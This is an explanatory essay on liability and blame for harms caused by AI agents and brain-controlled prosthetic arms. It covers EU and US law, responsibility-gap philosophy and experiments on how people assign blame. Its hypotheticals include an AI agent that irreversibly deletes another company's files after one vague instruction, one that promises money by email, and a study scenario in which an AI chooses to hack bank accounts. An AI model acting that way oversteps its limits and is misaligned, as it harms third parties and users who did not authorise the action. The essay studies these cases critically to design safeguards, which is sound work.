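3. If it does, but the technology still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, he has to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
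4. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

Even if Tom was partly at fault, the developer would owe his brother the full amount, because Tom is a third party to that claim. The developer might then recover some of it from Tom under national law.

Hartley would get nothing under these rules. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. If the agent had wiped Mara's family photos and she had no backup, she could claim for any resulting financial loss. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as the cost of Fowler's eggs. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the new rules with JPMorgan Chase's October 2026 warning that customers who give an agent their bank login will bear any resulting losses themselves.

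A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped Hartley. It covered claims based on fault, including claims by companies, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules again in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but largely leaves compensation to other laws, so it doesn't fill this gap.

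### When approval protects the manufacturer

Tom's brother could do much worse in the United States. In 1996, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery when his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York law, partly over the catheter's design and labelling. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law blocked these claims because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review. A federal statute stops states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court reasoned that a jury would impose such a requirement if it decided that an approved design should have been safer.

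High-risk implants generally need premarket approval from the FDA to be sold in the United States. If the FDA approved Tom's arm and decoder with a certain threshold, a jury probably couldn't hold the developer liable for not choosing a higher one. The statute makes no exception for bystanders, so his brother's claim would probably fail along with any claim by Tom.

He could still claim that this particular arm departed from the approved design, or that the developer broke a federal rule that state law also enforces. The protection generally doesn't cover devices that reached the market through the FDA's easier route, where the main test is whether a device is equivalent to an existing one. He could also sue the people who treated Tom. Cabrera and Carter-Johnson (2021), in *Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks*, count the surgeon who places a brain implant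 and the neurologist who programs it among those who might be responsible. But a court might hold that they owed a duty of care only to Tom. If the arm worked as approved and the clinic was careful, his brother may have nobody to sue.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the Court's opinion, argued that a jury sees the patient a design injured but not the patients it helped. That is a real problem when the injured person is a patient who might also have benefited. The argument is less convincing for the brother, who never agreed to the risk and gets no use from the arm. Under the EU directive, obeying the law is a defence only if the legal requirements caused the defect.

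### A "Reasonable Agent"

For AI agents, Yao proposes a standard of care that a court could check by looking at how the product works. Under this "Reasonable Agent" standard, the system should have four features:

- **Confirmation.** Before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or affects someone else, the agent describes it and waits for approval.
- **Openness about uncertainty.** If a person may rely on the agent's advice, it shows its sources and how confident it is.
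- **Checks during the task.** On long or sensitive tasks, the agent periodically makes sure that it is still pursuing what the user wanted.
- **Reliable logs.** The company keeps records that nobody can secretly alter. If records are missing, the court can hold that against whoever controlled them.

Mara's agent would fail the first test. Yao points out that coding agents such as Claude Code already ask for approval before running certain commands, but these checks mainly address technical risks. They may not stop an agent from promising 24,000 francs in an email.

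The standard is attractive because judges can tell whether an agent asked for confirmation without understanding neural networks. But a vague question like "Proceed with cleanup?" would technically count, even though it doesn't tell the user what the agent is about to do. Yao accepts that users may get used to approving everything, and that nobody has yet tested the proposal against court decisions or ordinary users' habits. The standard also wouldn't suit Tom's arm, since he can't confirm every movement of a spoon. Courts could sensibly treat a missing feature as evidence of carelessness, but they shouldn't assume a company was careful just because its product has all four features.

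### Intent without a mind

Gervais and Nay want courts to be able to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without pretending that it has a mind. They argue that legal intent was always partly a tool for assigning responsibility, as when courts attribute intent to corporations. They suggest five factors: how much initiative the system shows, whether it persists toward a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting is. Under their proposal, responsibility falls on people and companies, never on the software.

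Researchers tested persistence by asking an agent to build a server program while they introduced faults such as missing files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent repeatedly changed its methods but never its goal. This result makes it harder for a developer to call an agent's persistence a freak accident. It doesn't show that an agent picks the right goal when its user hasn't settled on one, because the researchers gave the agent a clear task.

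Gervais and Nay reply to the objection that this approach turns software into a legal person under another name. They say a court can treat conduct as intentional for one purpose, such as a product claim, without giving the system any rights or finding anyone guilty of a crime. That seems right. A more serious problem is that the five factors don't show who should pay. Mara's agent pursued a goal on its own initiative, but that could count against the developer who built it that way or against Mara, who set it running. It is also odd to treat behaviour as more intentional because nobody can explain it. That factor makes more sense as a reason to make the company produce evidence.

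### Why prosecutors rarely charge developers

A developer is usually far from the harm, and for most serious offences prosecutors would need to show that somebody at the company was at least reckless, and so knew of the risk. That knowledge is often scattered among employees. One engineer may have seen an implant-controlled arm shove a carer, another may know that the threshold for triggering a movement is low, and the manager who approves the release may know neither. Under US federal law, a company can be held liable for an employee's crime, and some courts have combined what several employees knew to establish the company's knowledge. But an individual defendant's guilt depends on that person's own state of mind.

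Every car maker knows that its cars will eventually hurt someone, so that knowledge isn't enough for blame either. The risk also has to be unjustifiable, which again depends on whether a safer design was available.

Gervais and Nay suggest that prosecutors look at the decision to release the system. Under that approach, prosecutors bringing a case against Tom's developer would need evidence that a manager read reports of the arm pushing people, knew a force limit would prevent it, and shipped the arm without one to meet a deadline. If the manager had refused to read the reports, a US prosecutor could argue wilful blindness.

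The prosecutor would also need an offence that fits. The Model Penal Code has one for recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. In England, a company can be guilty of corporate manslaughter if gross failures by its senior management cause a death, but that wouldn't cover a broken wrist. Mara's developer faces even less risk of conviction, because the computer-damage offences are hard to prove even against Mara, and nobody at the company knew about Hartley's server.

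### Dividing the $80,000

Most US states let a jury divide a loss by percentage of fault. Suppose Hartley had no backup, and Mara only wished the company gone and hadn't decided anything about its files. Suppose also that the court accepts a claim for this kind of loss.

In the first version, the developer supplied a confirmation step for deletions. The developer had found in tests that the agent sometimes deleted files on vague orders, but didn't tell the deployer. The deployer turned the step off to make the product feel faster and advertised the product as safe to leave unattended. Mara used the default settings.

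In the second version, the confirmation step was on, and both companies had disclosed the risk. Mara turned the step off after reading a clear warning about permanent deletion. A month earlier, the agent had wiped another supplier's folder, and she had changed nothing. The percentages are illustrative, and another jury could easily choose different ones.

| Who bears the loss | Deployer turned off the confirmation | Mara turned off the confirmation |
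|---|---|---|
| Mara | 15% ($12,000) | 70% ($56,000) |
| Deployer | 50% ($40,000) | 10% ($8,000) |
| Developer | 25% ($20,000) | 10% ($8,000) |
| Hartley, for keeping no backup | 10% ($8,000) | 10% ($8,000) |

The companies still bear a small share of the blame in the second version because they could have made deletions reversible. If Mara had decided to delete the files and told the agent to do it, the companies might bear no blame, since the agent would have done what she wanted.

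In California, a claimant can collect all of a financial loss, minus the claimant's own share, from any party at fault, whatever that party's percentage of fault. If both companies went bankrupt in the first version, Mara could owe Hartley $72,000 and have little hope of recovering the $60,000 beyond her own share from them. In some other states, she would owe only her $12,000 share, and Hartley would bear the rest.

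The percentages also don't measure guilt or moral blame. Nobody in the first version has clearly committed a crime. A manager who turned off the confirmation after an engineer objected deserves more moral blame than one who had never heard of the problem, but the company might owe the same amount in both cases.

### Too many questions, too few devices

A developer that must pay for unwanted deletions, but not for its users' wasted time, has a reason to make its agent ask for confirmation too often. Users would then stop reading the questions, and the developer could point to their clicks as proof of consent. Courts can reduce this incentive by considering whether a question was specific and rare enough for users to read, and by giving developers credit for making actions reversible. Competition also reduces it, since users can switch to an agent that interrupts them less.

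The objection is stronger for assistive devices, which have few buyers and may be expensive to develop. In the 1990s, some American companies stopped supplying raw materials for implants because of lawsuits over implants that other companies had made. Congress responded in 1998 by protecting most such suppliers. But those suppliers had little control over the finished implants, whereas Tom's developer chose the threshold.

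Suppose 2,000 people use the arm, and it injures ten bystanders a year at an average cost of $30,000. Compensation would come to $300,000 a year, or $150 per user, which is probably small compared with the price of a brain implant. Legal fees could be much higher than the compensation, and a single large award could bankrupt a company with so few customers. These are good reasons to insure the developer and keep claims simple, but not to leave Tom's brother paying for a broken wrist.

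## When no one is to blame

Suppose Tom's arm had never misfired before, his clinic had adjusted it properly, and the developer had chosen a sensible threshold and limited how hard the arm can push. The arm still pushes his brother, who falls awkwardly and breaks his wrist. It's hard to say what anyone did wrong.

Cases like this are central to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts with a Mars rover that a NASA technician steers from Earth. It falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. He thinks the technician had too little control to be responsible, so nobody is, and society bears the cost of the loss. A rover could instead steer itself, using pictures it took on Mars to learn which ground is easy to cross. If that rover falls into a hole, the technician gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say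 that the program was sound and that the rover relied on what it learned after landing.

His other examples include a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, adds a premise about the machine that Matthias doesn't argue for. The full argument is:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could foresee it.
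2. When a learning machine does harm, no human may have had enough of either.
3. The machine isn't a fit target for blame.
4. In such cases, therefore, no one is to blame.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the conclusion look broader than it is. Strict liability can make a company pay for harm it neither controlled nor foresaw. The argument is more plausible if it covers only moral blame and crimes that require fault.

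### What the makers could foresee

The premise about humans is the weakest. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. A manufacturer can be careless even if nobody could have predicted that particular failure. Matthias answers in a footnote that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help us decide who is responsible. But we don't expect guarantees from manufacturers. If a company knows that three lifts in a hundred will perform badly, it can fit a button that overrides the software.

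Weinberger and Greenbaum make a similar argument using a famous move by AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, that no professional would have programmed. Google's programmers couldn't take credit for the move, so perhaps an implant's engineers and user wouldn't be guilty of a crime that its software produced. The comparison isn't very convincing. Tom's developer had every reason to restrict the arm because it could injure someone, a danger that Google's programmers didn't have to consider when they let AlphaGo try any move.

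*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) attributes the results of all current AI systems mainly to design decisions. On this view, calling the systems agents diverts attention from the organisations that build and deploy them. That is a fair warning, but even a reasonable design decision can lead to harm.

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap reduces to older problems, either collective agency or "many hands", where so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. This probably describes many real cases, such as when several engineers each knew only part of a danger, but it doesn't describe cases where everyone took proper care.

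### Responsibility spread thin

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks AI is a new kind of agency. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, describes systems that act effectively without understanding or intention. Giessler's seminar slides, *AI Agents & Autonomous Action* (2026), summarise a 2025 article in which Floridi places such systems between persons and tools, because they act autonomously but can't be responsible. According to this summary, the user intended the goal but not the harm, the deployer configured the system but didn't choose the act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour. Each has some responsibility, but too little for responsibility to work as it should.

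This assumes that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it, which Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) rejects. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his death. Similarly, a deployer who recklessly turned off Mara's confirmations is no less to blame because the developer was reckless too. Floridi's account fits better when each party made only a small mistake.

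Kiener argues that harm from AI usually leaves too many responsible people, not too few. In one of his examples, Carol's software speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the poor grip combine. Kiener thinks both people must answer for the crash, because each contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes. They owe the victims an explanation, which may be as short as "I did my best, but I failed".

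This reply doesn't close Matthias's gap, because Kiener is explicitly discussing who must answer for a harm, not who is to blame for it. But it does mean Tom's brother can fairly ask the developer why it chose that threshold and what its tests showed, even if it turns out that nobody was careless.

### Blaming the machine, or accepting the gap

Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, disputes the premise about the machine. People make the law, so a legislature could make AI systems legally responsible alongside the humans involved. Waltermann is right about the law, although statutes in Idaho and Utah refuse AI legal personhood (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*). But legal responsibility wouldn't give anyone a moral reason to resent the software, and Hartley could collect nothing from a judgment against Mara's agent unless somebody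 had given the agent money.

Other philosophers accept the conclusion but don't think it matters much. Danaher reports Daniel Tigard's view that if neither the machine nor any human is a fit target for blame, nothing is missing, because it was a mistake to look for a culprit. This seems right about Tom's brother in the careful version of the case. He was unlucky and may want somebody to be angry with, but that doesn't mean anybody deserves his anger.

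Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who can save only one of two patients does something terrible whichever she chooses, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare her some of the moral burden. He limits the claim to certain choices of this kind. His argument has little bearing on Mara or Tom, since neither faced a tragic choice and nobody benefited from leaving the decision to a machine.

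### Looking through the software

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to find the human choices behind an AI system's behaviour without treating the system as a person. Under their proposal, called Operational Agency, a court would examine the system after the harm, using its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for a standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems affected one another, and use it to divide responsibility.

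The paper's example is a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never mentioned copying, and nobody can sue the software. The graph would lead back from the copying to whoever let the agent create others without limits.

In Mara's case, the safety features would be the most useful evidence, because a person decided whether to include a confirmation step. The agent's predictions could also help. If its records show that it predicted the deletion would be permanent, the developer could have made it tell Mara. The agent's pursuit of a goal is less helpful. Even if it spent hours trying to delete Hartley's files, that wouldn't show that Mara or anyone at the developer intended to lose them. If everyone took reasonable care, the graph would show what caused the harm without showing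 that anyone was to blame.

### When a case is like the sleepwalker's

Courts already accept that some harms are nobody's fault. Kenneth Parks's acquittal left nobody to blame for his mother-in-law's death, and the owners of the building in *Mansfield v Weetabix* had to bear their own loss. Few people think the courts should have found somebody else to blame.

An AI agent or brain implant differs from a sleepwalker because companies design it, test it and sell it. A case involving one is truly like these only if three things are true:

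- **No warning.** Nobody had a reason to expect this kind of harm that called for more care than they took. A dozen similar reports to the developer would be such a reason.
- **No available precaution.** The people involved couldn't reasonably have done anything more. Giving up the arm doesn't count, because Tom needs it to eat.
- **A reasonable design.** The developer compared thresholds, limited the arm's force and fixed the faults it found, even if a few unwanted movements remain.

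The careful version of Tom's case probably meets all three conditions. It is harder to construct a similar case for Mara, because software can pause before deleting files and restore them afterwards. Suppose her agent moves Hartley's files to a 30-day archive and tells both companies. If a fault that nobody could have detected destroys the archive that night, Hartley's loss is bad luck. It is much harder to believe that nobody could have done better in the original case, where the agent permanently deleted the files after one vague message.

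### The person standing nearest

Another danger is finding a culprit too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it.

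In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, rather than Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Her job was to watch the road, and she was at fault for not doing it. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

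Tom could easily become a crumple zone, since the arm is attached to him and he was angry. So could Mara, if she clicked "yes" to the deletion after approving 49 harmless actions that day. Her click proves that she was asked, but to judge her fairly we'd also want to know whether the question was clear, whether she had time to think about it, and whether saying no would have stopped the agent.

### Whom people blame

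In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with British and American participants to test how people assign blame. The first had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each from 0 to 100 on cause, blame and other measures.

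In the first experiment, the user only asked the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack the accounts. Participants rated the AI higher than the user for cause (80 against 42) and for blame (78 against 45). The effect sizes were 0.78 for cause and 0.66 for blame, calculated as the average difference between a participant's two ratings divided by how much that difference varied across participants. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

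The next two experiments varied who chose the crime and swapped the roles of human and AI.

| What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack banks, and it obeys | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| User asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| AI tells a human to hack banks, and the human obeys | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
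| AI asks for money, and a human chooses hacking | 94 | 25 | 1.80 |

When the AI chose to hack, people blamed it more than the user. But they judged a human who made the same choice more harshly, giving the human 94 points and the AI 74.

The fourth experiment added a developer that had either ignored worrying test results or skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause, and their ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had asked only for money. Their ratings of the AI barely changed. In the fifth experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but average blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI.

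These shifts are large for such small changes to a story, and should worry anyone who relies on a jury's instincts. If Tom stands trial alone, the jury may never hear about the developer's threshold tests, and his share of the blame could look bigger than it is. The results are weaker evidence against Elish's idea, because participants learned exactly who had done what. After a real accident, the nearest person's mistake is often easy to see, while a design choice is hidden in company files. All the participants also read about a deliberate bank theft, so the experiments don't show how people would judge a user who hadn't decided what she wanted.

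People's willingness to blame the AI also creates a practical problem. Under California's AB 316, a juror who thinks the software is mostly to blame would probably still have to divide the damages among people and companies.

### Paying without blaming

Danaher cites a European Commission report that separates a culpability gap, where no one is to blame, from a compensation gap, where there is no one to compensate the victim. A legislature can close the compensation gap without closing the other. Tom's brother needs money for treatment and lost wages even if nobody deserves blame.

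There are three main ways to compensate victims when no one is to blame. Under strict liability, the developer pays for injuries its product causes, even if the developer wasn't careless. The EU directive is narrower because it covers only defective products. Compulsory insurance ensures that money is available even if the company goes bankrupt. Roughly, Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. A no-fault fund pays victims directly. New Zealand has a very broad one, which covers accidental injuries of all kinds and in return bars most lawsuits over them. Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers pay for it.

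The schemes give developers quite different reasons to take care. In the earlier invented figures, Tom's model of arm injures ten bystanders a year, at an average cost of $30,000 each. Suppose the arm has no force limit, and adding one would cost the developer $200,000 a year and prevent eight of the ten injuries. The limit is worth adding because it would prevent $240,000 of harm a year. The table assumes that everyone with a valid claim gets paid, and ignores legal and administrative costs.

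| Scheme | Who pays the injured person | Developer's yearly cost without the limit | Developer's yearly cost with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer, if it was careless; otherwise no one | $240,000 | $200,000 |
| Strict liability | The developer | $300,000 | $260,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, with premiums based on the developer's record | The insurer | $300,000 | $260,000 |
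| Fund paid for equally by ten similar developers | The fund | $300,000 | $476,000 |
| Fund paid for by taxpayers | The fund | $0 | $200,000 |

Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to add the limit, but two injuries a year would still happen. Those victims get nothing under negligence, while under strict liability the developer pays them and probably raises the price of the arm. Spread over 2,000 users, the $260,000 comes to $130 each a year, which Tom or his health insurer would pay.

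The shared fund pays everyone who is injured, but it rewards developers for leaving out the limit. If one developer adds the limit, the fund saves $240,000, but the developer gets only $24,000 of that. Charging each company according to its own injury record would fix this, though a small company's record may depend mostly on luck.

Weinberger and Greenbaum would combine their fund for people hurt by brain-controlled devices with limits on the civil and criminal liability of users and developers. They worry that the risk of lawsuits or prosecution would deter companies from making the devices. They don't say who would pay into the fund, which matters because limiting lawsuits removes developers' main financial reason to add the force limit. A fund that could recover its money from careless developers would preserve that incentive while paying victims quickly.

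Their case for limiting criminal liability is weaker. Paying Tom's brother promptly doesn't require a promise not to prosecute a manager who knowingly shipped a dangerous arm, or a user who hits someone on purpose and blames the device. Weinberger and Greenbaum acknowledge that users might do this and would leave such cases to the courts. Whether the manager or the user was at fault, the fund could pay the victim and then claim the money back.

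Hartley's loss needs different treatment because injury funds don't usually cover wiped files and a business can insure its own data. If a scheme always paid the full $80,000, Hartley would have less reason to keep backups, so it would make sense to pay less to a business that had none. Compulsory insurance for AI agents could also make users more careful. An insurer could charge Mara more if she turned off confirmations or gave the agent access to another company's files, and she would find out what that access might cost before anything went wrong.
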